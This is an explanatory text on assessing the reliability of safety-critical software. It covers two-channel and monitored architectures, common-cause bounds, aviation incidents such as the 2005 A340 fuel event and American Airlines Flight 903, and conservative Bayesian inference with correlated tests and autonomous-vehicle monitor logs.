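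Suppose there is a 0.001 chance that the proof is flawed and a 0.01 chance that the specification is wrong. If pA is 0.001, an assessor who counts only flawed proofs calculates a system pfd of 0.000001. But the chance that B is imperfect could be as high as 0.011, which gives a system pfd of 0.000011, eleven times as high.

Littlewood and Rushby also object that doubt about the specification is epistemic, since further study could reveal whether the specification is right, whereas the argument above is about chances that remain when pA and pB are known. They therefore keep perfection as the property in the formula and treat a proof as evidence that should lower the assessor's estimate of pB.

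### When the doubts are linked

A real assessor does not know pA or pB. If the two tend to be high together, multiplying their averages gives too low a figure, as with the careful and sloppy developers.

Suppose the assessor sees a 1% chance that both teams misunderstood what the reactor needs, in which case A fails on one demand in 20 and B is certain to be imperfect. Otherwise, A's pfd is 0.0005 and B is perfect. Testing might not reveal the misunderstanding if the people who wrote the oracle shared it. The averages for the two channels are about 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the bound on the system's pfd is now 0.01 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.0005, which is fifty times the product of the averages.

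Littlewood and Rushby argue that shared causes of this kind are the only sound reason for an assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be linked. These causes include misunderstood requirements, shared sensors, and any mechanism that coordinates the channels. They do not think the difficulty of particular demands should matter. If A fails more often on some kinds of demand, this need not reduce confidence in B, because a machine-checked proof is as credible for hard cases as for easy ones.

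Zhao and colleagues, including Littlewood, later took a somewhat different view. They point out that seeing A fail may suggest the whole problem is difficult and could reasonably make an assessor less confident in B. This seems more realistic, since developers are more likely to write a wrong specification for a difficult problem, and a proof would not correct the specification.

To deal with linked beliefs, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C that the channels have a fault in common. They assume that if there is one, the whole system fails on every demand. If there isn't, they treat the assessor's beliefs about the channels as independent and multiply the averages, PA and PB. By the formula for total probability,

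system pfd ≤ C × 1 + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

Their example uses 0.00001 for C, 0.001 for PA and 0.01 for PB:

0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002.

C contributes half of the result, so improving the channels soon stops helping. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works the same example with a PB of 0.001 and gets about 0.000011. The table continues the series with the same C and PA.

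| Probability that B is imperfect | Bound on system pfd |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 0.001 | 0.000011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000101 |
| 0 | 0.00001 |

### The floor and the claim limit

The system's pfd can never be better than C, so the assessor has to decide how low C can go. Littlewood and Rushby think the chance of a real common-cause failure might plausibly be as low as one in 10 million, because the channels share so little. They use a higher value, one in 100,000, so that C also covers any other links between the assessor's beliefs.

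They borrow this number from British practice on claim limits. Guidance for civil nuclear plants recommended that assessors never put the probability of a common-cause failure below 0.00001. The 1998 study group supported the same limit for redundant channels that run identical copies of one program. Littlewood and Rushby interpret such limits as a judgement that some doubt about the top-level requirements will always remain. Designers sometimes want to claim much lower probabilities. Zhao and colleagues mention a claimed pfd of one in a billion, 10,000 times lower than the limit, for the combined control and safety systems of a newer reactor design, the UK EPR.

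A C of 0.00001 means that the assessor is 99.999% sure that the channels have no critical fault in common. That is a bold claim if wrong requirements are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems, as Rushby believes. In the example of the misunderstood reactor, C would have to be 0.01, so the bound could not be lower than 0.01.

One defence is that a shared fault probably wouldn't defeat both channels on every demand. If there is a 1 in 400 chance of a shared fault, and it would defeat both channels on one demand in 1,000, it adds only 0.0000025 to the system's pfd, well within the limit. But this requires an estimate of how often a shared fault would cause failures, which the assumption that the system always fails was meant to avoid. Littlewood and Povyakalo consider C the hardest of the three numbers to justify, because people judge dependence badly and there is usually little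 evidence about it.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo look for conclusions that hold however the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB are linked. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that pB, the proportion of imperfect programs that B's development process would produce, is also below 0.0001. If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. This conclusion can be wrong only if at least one of the claims is wrong, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's pfd is below one in 100 million.

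The rule doesn't require C or independence, because the chance that at least one of two claims is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. The same calculation works for several pairs of claims. For example, an assessor who is also 99% confident of a weaker claim about A and 99.9% confident of a weaker claim about B can be 98.9% confident of the product of those weaker claims.

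However, the result is a level of confidence in a pfd, not the probability that the system will fail, and it ignores how bad the system might be in the remaining 15% of cases. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong, and if they are, A fails on every demand and B is certain to be imperfect. The probability of failure on the next demand could then be about 5%, even though the assessor is 85% confident in a pfd of one in 100 million. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that, in general, this worst case roughly equals the smaller of the two doubts, which is usually far larger than the product of the claims.

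The assessor can get a much lower worst-case probability of failure by ruling out the most extreme possibilities, but has to justify being certain about them. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that pB is below 0.01, which gives a worst-case probability of failure of about 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that pA is no higher than 0.001 and pB no higher than 0.1, the formula gives about 0.000005. Littlewood and Povyakalo print 0.00001, apparently through an arithmetic slip, but Zhao and colleagues later got about 0.000005 in a nearly identical example.

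Another option is to use the spread of the assessor's beliefs. Littlewood and Povyakalo have heard assessors argue that they can make up for possible dependence by multiplying two deliberately pessimistic numbers. This works if each number is pessimistic enough:

system pfd ≤ (average of pA + its standard deviation) × (average of pB + its standard deviation).

In the example of the misunderstood reactor, the standard deviations are about 0.005 and 0.1, much larger than the averages, because the assessor allows a small chance of a very bad outcome. The formula gives about 0.00065, which is higher than the correct figure of 0.0005 and so errs on the side of caution. The assessor only needs to know how uncertain they are about each channel separately, not how the two uncertainties are related.

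### A channel that is almost perfect

The proof works only if B is perfect, which testing cannot show. Zhao and colleagues therefore require only that B be *quasi-perfect*, meaning that its pfd is no higher than a small threshold, ε. For a reactor that faces two demands a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 0.0001, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in the 100 demands.

The derivation is almost the same, with pB now standing for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. The difference is that the system can also fail when B is quasi-perfect, if both channels fail on the same demand. B itself fails on at most ε of all demands, so this adds at most ε × (1 − pB), and

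system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Setting ε to zero gives the original bound. A does nothing to reduce the new term, because the few demands on which a quasi-perfect B fails might all be demands on which A fails too. The threshold ε therefore has to be much lower than the product of pA and pB. With a pA of 0.001 and a pB of 0.01, the product is 0.00001. An ε of one in a million raises the bound to about 0.000011, while the reactor's threshold of 0.0001 raises it to about 0.00011. A channel that is good enough on its own for the reactor's whole lifetime may therefore not qualify as nearly perfect in this formula.

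The advantage is that testing can eventually make an assessor almost certain of quasi-perfection, even under the worst prior. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the threshold for quasi-perfection is a pfd of one in a million. The assessor believes before testing that B has at least a 90% chance of being perfect and at most a 7.4% chance of a pfd above about 0.0014. The second belief is loosely based on Knight and Leveson's experiment, where two of the 27 programs had a pfd above that level. The table compares their results with the worst case for perfection, calculated from the same two beliefs with the group's earlier formula.

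| Failure-free demands on B | Worst-case chance that B is imperfect | Worst-case chance that B is not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 0.00013% |

There is hardly any difference up to 100,000 demands, because a program with a pfd just above one in a million would probably pass that many. By 10 million it would almost certainly have failed. But a clean record that long would also demonstrate that B alone has a pfd below one in a million, without relying on channel A or any belief about perfection. Quasi-perfection is more helpful when the assessor already has strong reasons to think B's pfd is zero or close to it, but does not want the argument to depend on it being exactly zero.

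### One demand and a whole lifetime

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the probability of failure on a single random demand. Treating this probability as a fixed pfd makes predictions for a whole lifetime too pessimistic, as it does for a single program that may be perfect.

With a pA of 0.001 and a pB of 0.01, and leaving C aside for the moment, the bound for one demand is 0.00001. A system that really failed at random once in 100,000 demands would have a chance of 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of failing at least once in 10,000 demands. But B's imperfection is settled once. The system can fail only if B is imperfect, and then at most as often as A does, so

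P(system ever fails in n demands) ≤ pB × [1 − (1 − pA)ⁿ].

For 10,000 demands, this is 0.01 × 0.99995, or about 1%.

| Demands | Chance of any failure, if each demand carried a separate risk of 0.00001 | Bound when B's imperfection is settled once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 1.0% |

The better calculation makes almost no difference for a reactor that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime. It helps a lot for a system that faces 10,000, even though the expected number of failures is 0.1 with either calculation. There is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, and if it is, the worst case is about ten failures.

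As the number of demands grows, the bound approaches pB, which is also the bound for B alone. Channel A then adds nothing to the guarantee that the system will never fail, because even a reliable A will eventually fail and, under the formula's assumption, an imperfect B will fail with it. A still limits how often the system can fail and provides most of the protection in the early years, but a better guarantee over a long life requires a smaller pB.

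Shared faults also matter more over a lifetime. The fault with a 1 in 400 chance of existing, which would make both channels fail on one demand in 1,000, adds only 0.0000025 to the probability of failure on a single demand. Over 10,000 demands it would almost certainly cause a failure if it existed, so it adds 0.25% to the chance that the system ever fails. If an assessor had entered it in the formula as a C of 0.0000025, treating it as a fault that is very unlikely to exist but always causes failure, its lifetime contribution would be calculated as 0.00025%, which is a thousand times too low. Assuming that a shared fault always causes failure is pessimistic for a given probability that the fault exists, but it becomes optimistic if the assessor chooses C to match the risk on one demand and then uses it for a lifetime.

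## What does a possibly perfect monitor add, and what can it miss?

The two-channel formula suits a reactor because shutting it down makes it safe, and an unnecessary shutdown usually costs only money. Nobody can switch off an airliner's fuel system in mid-flight, so aircraft designers need a different arrangement. Littlewood and Rushby extend their reasoning to *monitored architectures*, in which a complex operational channel runs the system continuously and a simple monitor only checks it.

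If the monitor detects unsafe behaviour, it raises an alarm and other systems stop using the operational channel's outputs. The aircraft then loses that function, which may still be dangerous, so a spare system or the pilots must take over. This is practical more often than one might expect, because aircraft already carry spare equipment in case hardware fails.

The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to prove that it meets its specification. They can also use *runtime verification* tools, which generate a monitor from a formal statement of the property to check.

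### Missed failures

The operational channel has no separate demands, so the bounds use failure rates per hour. For dangerous failures that the monitor misses, Littlewood and Rushby derive

rate of missed failures ≤ M1 + FA × PB1.

FA is the rate at which the operational channel violates a safety property. PB1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it could miss such a violation. M1 is the rate of missed failures caused by anything the two channels share, such as a sensor that feeds both. The other two terms exclude those failures. The product of FA and PB1 has the same justification as in the two-channel formula, and it again assumes the worst case, here that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

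Aviation guidance suggests that a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor can satisfy the requirements for a Level A system. We can use the formula to check this against the target rates for those levels. If the operational channel just meets the Level C target, FA is one failure in 100,000 hours. With a PB1 of 0.001, which Littlewood and Rushby call a modest claim, the product is one in 100 million hours. This is a thousand times better than the channel alone, but ten times worse than the Level A target of one in a billion. Reaching that target would take a PB1 of 0.0001, the most optimistic value in Rushby's range, and M1 would have to be zero.

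M1 limits the result just as C did for two channels. Littlewood and Rushby expect M1 to be smaller than C because it only has to cover shared equipment. They argue that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels should otherwise be independent, since one follows detailed software requirements and the other checks safety directly. This seems optimistic if the same people wrote both and misunderstood the hazard.

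### False alarms

A monitor that never raised an alarm would never raise a false one, and a monitor that always did would never miss a failure. The monitor therefore needs a second probability of imperfection, PB2, for the possibility that it could raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. The bound is

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + FB2 × PB2.

FB2 is the false-alarm rate if the monitor is imperfect in this way, and M2 covers false alarms from shared equipment.

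Suppose that an imperfect monitor would raise a false alarm every hour, that PB2 is 0.001, and that M2 is negligible. The bound on the false-alarm rate is then one in 1,000 hours. The same probability of imperfection gave a much lower rate of missed failures, because a missed failure also requires the operational channel to fail, which happens only once in 100,000 hours. A false alarm can happen in any hour of normal flight.

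This monitor would raise, on average, about 100 false alarms for every real failure it caught. Littlewood and Rushby compare the two risks by multiplying each rate by the harm from its worst consequences. On that basis, the monitor is worth having only if a missed failure would do more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

If false alarms are expensive, the designers might want no more than one in a million hours. With FB2 still at one per hour, PB2 would have to be one in a million, far below any value that Rushby considers credible. Testing offers a way out. If the monitor runs for about 4,600 hours without a false alarm, the assessor can have 99% confidence that its false alarm rate is below one in 1,000 hours. Using that rate for FB2, a PB2 of 0.001 is enough:

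0.001 × 0.001 = one in a million per hour.

Multiplying these two estimates assumes that the assessor's beliefs about them are independent. Littlewood and Rushby question whether an imperfect monitor's failure rate should depend on its chance of being imperfect. But the two would be linked for an assessor who was unsure whether the developers had been careful or sloppy.

### A low-fuel warning that never reached the pilots

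On 8 February 2005, a Virgin Atlantic Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one of its four engines over the Netherlands. About 12 minutes later, a second engine began to lose power. The pilots opened valves that let the engines share fuel, the second engine recovered, and they landed at Amsterdam on three engines. The tanks feeding the two engines had run dry, although the aircraft was carrying about 27 tonnes of fuel when the first engine stopped.

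According to *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (2007), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), two computers controlled the movement of fuel between tanks, with one in command and the other standing by. Almost eight hours before the first engine stopped, the computer in command lost control of the pumps and valves. Its data lines to the warning system also failed. The other computer did not take over, probably because its self-checks had given it a lower health rating.

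A separate device also measured the fuel and could signal that a tank was nearly empty. But the designers had programmed the aircraft's warning computer to ignore this signal unless both control computers had failed, and one of them still appeared to be working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the rule was meant to prevent false alarms, because the control computers had better sensor data. The rule made the backup alarm depend on the system it was backing up. In their formula, this failure belongs in M1, because the same rule would have suppressed the alarm from a monitor with flawless code.

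The AAIB also found a more ordinary fault in a checker. A processor inside the commanding computer should have detected that no low-fuel warning had been issued and shut that computer down so that the other could take over, but software errors prevented it from doing so.

Another checker in the same computers caused frequent false alarms because its clock drifted out of step with the processor it was checking. In the three months before the incident, fault messages from the fuel computers appeared on an average of 39% of flights by the airline's A340-600s. The airline told crews that they need not record a single fault if a reset cleared it. When one computer failed soon after take-off and would not reset, the crew carried on without much concern. The AAIB did not think these false alarms caused the fuel system to fail, but people had learned from them to disregard the system's warnings,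 an effect that designers could easily overlook.

Littlewood and Rushby think a better monitor would have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks. The AAIB's timeline supports this view. The tank feeding the first engine fell below its normal minimum at 19:41, while more than five tonnes sat unused in the centre tank. A check on distribution could have raised an alarm then, nearly eight hours before the engine stopped at 03:28. The backup low-fuel signal would have given less than half an hour's warning.

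However, the control computers already had a check of this kind. They should have warned the pilots at 19:41 that fuel was not leaving the centre tank, but the failed data lines probably kept the warning from reaching the cockpit. Monitoring a better property would therefore have helped only if the monitor had its own way to alert the pilots. Airbus's remedy included wiring the separate fuel-measuring devices directly to the warning computers, so that a low-fuel warning no longer depended on the control computers.

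### A correct check at the wrong moment

On 12 May 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, slowed down too much near West Palm Beach, Florida. The stall warning sounded, and the aircraft rolled steeply from side to side and fell more than 3,000 feet. One passenger was seriously hurt. As the pilots tried to recover, they lost their main flight displays for two or three seconds and had only the standby instruments.

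The US National Transportation Safety Board explained why in the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1998). The computers that draw the displays also check whether the incoming data is plausible. If the roll angle changes by more than 40 degrees per second, they restart and test themselves in case the data is unreliable. On Flight 903 the data was accurate, because the aircraft really was rolling that fast. (Littlewood and Rushby describe the event as the reset of a faulty-looking data bus, while the NTSB's letter describes a self-test by the display computers. The mistaken inference is the same in both accounts.)

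Thousands of hours of normal flight would probably not have revealed this problem. Airbus told the NTSB that it was the first report of such a reset during an upset. A long record without false alarms can therefore support a low FB2 even though the monitor is almost certain to raise one in a rare emergency. Littlewood and Rushby's use of the worst-case harm from a false alarm also matters. Losing the displays for three seconds in level flight would do little harm, so an average over all flights would understate the danger.

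### Perfect code and an imperfect property

The monitor on Flight 903 did what its designers had specified. Littlewood and Rushby call its action "inappropriate" rather than "incorrect" because the problem was the choice of what to check. A monitor can't observe unreliable data directly, so it has to check something measurable that usually indicates the danger, such as the roll rate. They use *fidelity* to mean how closely the checked property matches the danger.

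A program either compares the roll rate with 40 degrees per second correctly in every case or it doesn't, so an assessor can assign it a probability of perfection. But a reading above 40 may mean a broken sensor on one flight and a real emergency on another. Because fidelity varies from case to case like this, assessors have to measure it as a reliability. The bounds don't include fidelity, because they cover only violations of the property that the monitor checks.

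Suppose that a fuel monitor's property detects 95% of the operational channel's dangerous failures, and that these happen once in 100,000 hours. The property then misses

0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0000005 failures per hour,

or one in 2 million hours. That is 50 times the contribution from a PB1 of 0.001. Proving beyond doubt that the monitor's code is perfect would reduce the total by only about 2%.

Fidelity is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the property misses fewer than one dangerous failure in 1,000, the assessor would need to see it detect all of about 3,000 representative failures. At one failure in 100,000 hours, collecting that many would take 300 million hours. Engineers can simulate failures instead, but only the kinds they have thought of.

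Changing the threshold usually improves one kind of fidelity and worsens the other. If the display computers tolerated a faster roll, they would reset less often in real emergencies but accept more bad data from broken sensors. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor from the data available on Flight 903. They would have considered a larger redesign, such as a fault-tolerant data bus or checksums that reveal corrupted data. The NTSB asked for a smaller change, modifying the software so that this reset could not happen during an upset.

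### Where the properties should come from

Littlewood and Rushby advise against taking the properties to monitor from the operational channel's own requirements, because critical software usually meets its detailed requirements already, and the faults that remain are often in the requirements themselves. In their view, the A340's designers had the wrong idea of how to judge a fuel computer's health. A monitor that checked the computers against their requirements would have repeated the mistake. An aircraft can also get into danger while every component meets its own requirements.

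They recommend taking the properties a monitor checks from the safety case, which they also use to define perfection, rather than from component requirements. Component requirements mostly describe tasks, such as opening a valve when a tank falls to a certain level. A safety case contains conditions that must always hold, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel, whatever the valves are doing. Checking those conditions can reveal a failure even if nobody foresaw its cause.

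If the safety case were entirely sound, the operational channel would satisfy these properties and the monitor would be unnecessary. The monitor is there in case the argument that the channel satisfies them is wrong. It gives no protection against a hazard that the safety case leaves out, because it has no property to check for that hazard.

### Missing a deadline

In 2010, Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, applied the same mathematics to computations that finish too late. A flight-control program that calculates the right command after its deadline has still failed. Their design has two working channels rather than a monitor. Channel A runs all the software, and engineers estimate its running times by measurement. Channel B runs only the critical computations on a simpler schedule, and engineers use mathematical analysis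 to calculate an upper limit on how long each one can take. The system has a timing failure only if both channels miss the same deadline, so

rate of missed deadlines ≤ A's rate × probability that B is imperfect.

Evidence about timing failures is easier to collect than evidence about most software failures, because a timing oracle needs little more than a clock. Burns and Littlewood also argue that measurement and mathematical analysis share no assumptions, so the assessor can multiply the two estimates without adding a term for dependence between doubts about them.

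They consider a probability of imperfection below 0.001 reasonable for a simple channel B, even though timing analysis has been wrong before. A method for analysing a data network used in cars, supposedly proved correct in 1994, turned out in 2007 to have a flaw that could make its results too optimistic. By then, manufacturers had used it for at least 20 million cars. The researchers say the flaw would not have led to missed deadlines in those cars, because there was enough slack elsewhere.

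They think the whole system can achieve a rate below one missed deadline in 10 million hours. If the probability of imperfection is 0.001, channel A must miss no more than one deadline in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 hours without a miss, or roughly six months with ten copies running in parallel.

All of this assumes that the deadlines are right. If the engineers allow 50 milliseconds for a correction that an aircraft needs within 40, both channels can meet every deadline and still respond too late to keep the aircraft stable. Burns and Littlewood treat that as a failure of the requirements and leave it out of their failure rate.

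## What happens when the test data are not what the model assumes?

The sample sizes for testing and the guarantees of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) both rely on (1 − pfd)ⁿ as the probability that a program handles n demands without failure. This formula is correct only if the test demands come from the real operational profile, the outcomes are independent, the pfd stays constant, and the oracle reliably distinguishes success from failure. CBI takes the worst case over the assessor's possible priors, but all four assumptions stay fixed. If one of them is false, the supposed worst case can be too optimistic.

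### Unrepresentative tests, changing conditions and missed failures

The shutdown program described earlier hangs when the pressure drops during a sensor's self-test, which happens on one demand in 1,000. It should have only a 1% chance of passing a test of 4,603 demands. If the simulator produces that combination ten times too rarely, the chance rises to 63%, and if the simulator never produces it, the program will pass a test of any length. If engineers instead deliberately include many difficult demands, the program will look worse than it is, which is safe but might lead them to reject a good program.

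A pfd that varies with conditions is not a problem as long as the test and the plant's future contain the same mix of conditions, but the harder conditions may come later. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, raises this objection to CBI for driverless cars, whose record might consist mostly of miles on quiet motorways. Popov's alternative gives each set of conditions its own failure probability and treats the mix as uncertain too. In some contrived examples, its predictions are more pessimistic than CBI's, and an accident-free record can leave the assessor more worried than before.

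This could happen, for example, if the record shows that difficult conditions are more common than expected. Suppose an assessor expects one demand in ten to be difficult, with a pfd of 0.001 on those demands and almost zero on the rest. The overall pfd is then 0.0001. If 30 of the first 100 demands are difficult and the assessor accepts this as the true proportion, the predicted pfd nearly triples. The program's success on those 30 demands hardly offsets the increase, because a program with a pfd of 0.001 would almost always complete 30 demands without failure.

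If the test oracle misses half of all failures, 4,603 demands without an observed failure support a pfd of 0.002 instead of 0.001. An oracle based on the same misunderstanding as the program misses every failure that misunderstanding causes. An oracle that reports failures where there are none makes the program look less reliable than it is.

In practice, errors in the test data are probably more likely to go unnoticed if they make the program look more reliable than it is. When a test reports a failure, someone investigates and may discover that the oracle was wrong, but nobody has a reason to check when no failures are reported.

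### When one outcome affects the next

Test outcomes can depend on each other. A plant's readings change gradually, so a dangerous combination of readings may last for several demands in a row. A failure may also corrupt the program's memory and make the next failure more likely. Independence is easier to defend when demands are rare and both the program and its surroundings return to a fresh state between them.

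Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao study this problem in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They use a model that the statistician Klotz published in 1973. Its two unknowns are the pfd, x, and the chance, λ, that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the outcomes are independent. If λ is higher, failures cluster, and if it is lower, failures and successes tend to alternate.

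The pfd has to be the same on every demand, which fixes the chance that a success is followed by a failure at (1 − λ)x / (1 − x). The chance of n successes in a row is therefore

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The table applies this to a program with a pfd of 0.001 and the test of 4,603 demands.

| Chance that another failure follows a failure | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1% |
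| 0.5 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 63% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

When λ is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, so with the same pfd there are a tenth as many runs. The test would have to be about ten times as long to be as hard to pass. When λ is 1, every demand has the same result as the first, so a longer test is no harder to pass than a short one.

An assessor usually has good reasons to believe that test outcomes are independent but can't be certain. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state a probability that outcomes cluster. If no test has failed, the worst case assigns this probability to a program whose pfd is just above the required limit and whose outcomes are totally dependent, because such a program would almost certainly have passed every test.

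The next table uses their results for a required pfd of 0.0001. The first assessor gives the program a 70% probability of perfection and is certain of independence. The second also gives it 70% but sees a 5% chance of clustering. The third has the same 5% doubt and is 70% confident that the pfd is at most 0.00001, but won't claim that it might be zero.

| Failure-free demands | Possibly perfect, independence certain | Possibly perfect, 5% doubt | No claim of perfection, 5% doubt |
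|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 86.4% | 83.1% | 81.7% |
| 30,000 | 97.9% | 91.8% | 89.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 93.3% | 83.7% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 93.3% | 0.06% |

The third assessor's guaranteed confidence rises at first and then collapses. Even a program with a pfd of 0.00001 would probably fail in a million independent demands, whereas total dependence can explain a failure-free record of any length. Perfection explains such a record equally well, so the second assessor's confidence never falls. It levels off at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.05), or 93.3%, because more successes cannot distinguish perfection from total dependence.

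Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for three assessors with ordinary smooth priors and a 5% doubt in each direction. At first, the results with and without the doubt were almost the same. They stayed close longest for the assessor who was most confident in the program beforehand.

Much smaller doubts matter when the required confidence is high. For a program with a 70% probability of perfection, Salako and Zhao calculate that 100,000 clean tests support 99% confidence in a pfd of 0.000037 if independence is certain. Their formula gives 0.000039 if the assessor has a 0.1% doubt about independence, and about 0.00005 if the doubt is 0.5%. If the doubt is above about 0.7%, no number of clean tests can give 99% confidence in any small pfd. For 95% confidence, the limit on the doubt is about 3.7%.

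Assessors can therefore neglect dependence when the doubt is well below these limits, or when the test is short enough that the limits hardly matter, as in the first row of the table. The possibility that outcomes alternate has almost no effect on the result when the test shows no failures, because a program that alternated between failure and success would have failed during the test.

#### What does total dependence represent?

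The worst case looks strange for a shutdown program. If λ is really 1, a program that passes its first test will pass every later demand in the same sequence, so its high pfd can't hurt anyone unless a new sequence begins, as could happen when engineers move the program from the simulator to the plant. Salako and Zhao also give less literal explanations for a misleading run of successes, such as unusually easy tests or an oracle that misses failures. The 5% is then best read as doubt about the whole test, including the simulator and the oracle.

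For the same reason, this kind of dependence weakens some other claims much less. For example, an assessor may want to know whether a system already in service will survive for as long again. In Klotz's model, the chance of a failure after a success is constant, so it can replace the pfd in the earlier formula. An assessor with a 0.9 probability of perfection can still claim a survival probability of at least about 97.4%, provided that future use continues the same sequence under the same conditions. Salako and Zhao suggest studying whether such predictions are more robust than claims about the pfd, but they don't derive this result.

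A few failures can even help, because a program that has both failed and succeeded can't have totally dependent outcomes. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty after enough further successes, though this may take a very long test. But if the assessor's doubt about independence was too strong to begin with, confidence stays at zero. This is little use for a reactor, because after a failure the program would go back for repair and the test would start again.

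### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

An accurate log can still lack information the assessor needs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a driverless car. Whenever the main driving software proposes a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly (a false alarm). In the paper's invented example, it makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, such as dry city streets by day, and misses two dangers and raises two false alarms.

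Determining which kind of failure occurred takes work. If the monitor allows a movement, the recordings usually show whether it was safe. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad mention an American trial of connected cars that recorded video, along with data ten times a second, and analysts later sorted the alerts into valid and false ones. A less detailed log might record only that the monitor failed four times.

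An assessor with the cheaper log could treat all four failures alike and apply CBI to the total. This seems cautious but can go wrong. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails on at most 0.0001 of its decisions, is certain that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 0.00001, and wants to claim that the total failure probability is at most 0.0002. (These numbers are much less demanding than the paper's, so 50,000 decisions are enough to show the effect.) Salako and Muhammad's theorems then give the following results.

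| What the log shows | Guaranteed confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Four failures, kinds unknown | 88% |
| Two of each kind | 88% |
| Three of one kind, one of the other | 42% |
| Four of one kind | 1% |

An assessor using the less detailed log happens to get the right answer when there are two failures of each kind. If all four failures were missed dangers, the assessor would have 88% confidence when the full record supports only 1%.

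The paper's four theorems differ in whether the log gives the kinds of failure and whether the assessor can state a minimum probability for each kind or only for the total. In all four, the worst prior puts the 90% on the acceptable monitor least likely to produce the record, and the 10% on the unacceptable monitor most likely to produce it.

If the log gives only the total number of failures, the least favourable acceptable monitor is one that should fail about once in 50,000 decisions, so four failures would be surprising but possible. If the log shows that all four failures were missed dangers, the least favourable acceptable monitor is one with a 0.00001 chance of missing a danger and a 0.00009 chance of a false alarm. That monitor would probably have raised four or five false alarms and missed no dangers, so the record is strong evidence against it.

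#### Recovering from one failure

Salako and Muhammad's own comparison uses far stricter targets. Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails on at most about one decision in 9 billion, and must reach 95% confidence in a slightly weaker claim. All four theorems require the same number of decisions if the monitor never fails, because there are no failures to classify. They differ when the monitor fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions.

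If the log doesn't record the kind of failure, the assessor needs roughly another 10 billion correct decisions to return to 95% confidence. If it does, and the assessor is certain that neither kind is rarer than one in 10¹⁵, the assessor needs about 10 trillion. If the log records the kind but the assessor has stated a minimum only for the total failure probability, confidence falls to zero and never recovers, because the 90% might have belonged entirely to monitors that never fail in this way.

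The last result reflects the assessor's beliefs more than the monitor itself. Few engineers think that a real monitor can never miss a danger, and setting a small minimum for each kind of failure removes the problem. Salako and Muhammad warn that their targets are illustrative and don't correspond to accident rates. But the smaller example shows that the error doesn't depend on extreme numbers.

An assessor can safely use a log that records only the total number of failures by calculating the result for every possible split of the failures and taking the lowest. For any single prior, the result from the total is a weighted average of the results for the different splits, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. In the smaller example, the assessor could claim only 1% confidence this way. If the failures were two of each kind, sorting them would raise this to 88%.

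### Testing the model with CBI

CBI found the worst prior in each of these cases, but it assumed that the model correctly described how likely each program was to produce the record, and that the record contained everything relevant. In their earlier paper, Salako and Muhammad call CBI's conservatism "relative, not absolute", since the worst prior depends on the statistical model as well as on the observations, the assessor's beliefs and the claim. They likewise explain that CBI was more optimistic than Popov's model because it ignored the driving conditions, and that a version that included them would have been at least as cautious.

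An assessor can use CBI itself to check how much the result depends on the model, with a method that Salako and Zhao proposed a few years earlier. The assessor replaces the simple model with a slightly more general one that includes it as a special case, states how much they doubt the simple model, and recalculates the worst case. If the result hardly changes, the simple model was good enough for this claim. If they doubt the new model too, they can repeat the process with a still more general one.

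Salako and Muhammad apply this check to their assumption of independence. In the larger model, the chances of a success, a missed danger and a false alarm all depend on what happened at the previous decision. If there is any doubt about independence, confidence that the monitor fails on fewer than 1% of its decisions first rises and then falls towards zero as the clean record grows. The two models agree for longer when the assessor starts with more confidence in both the monitor and independence.

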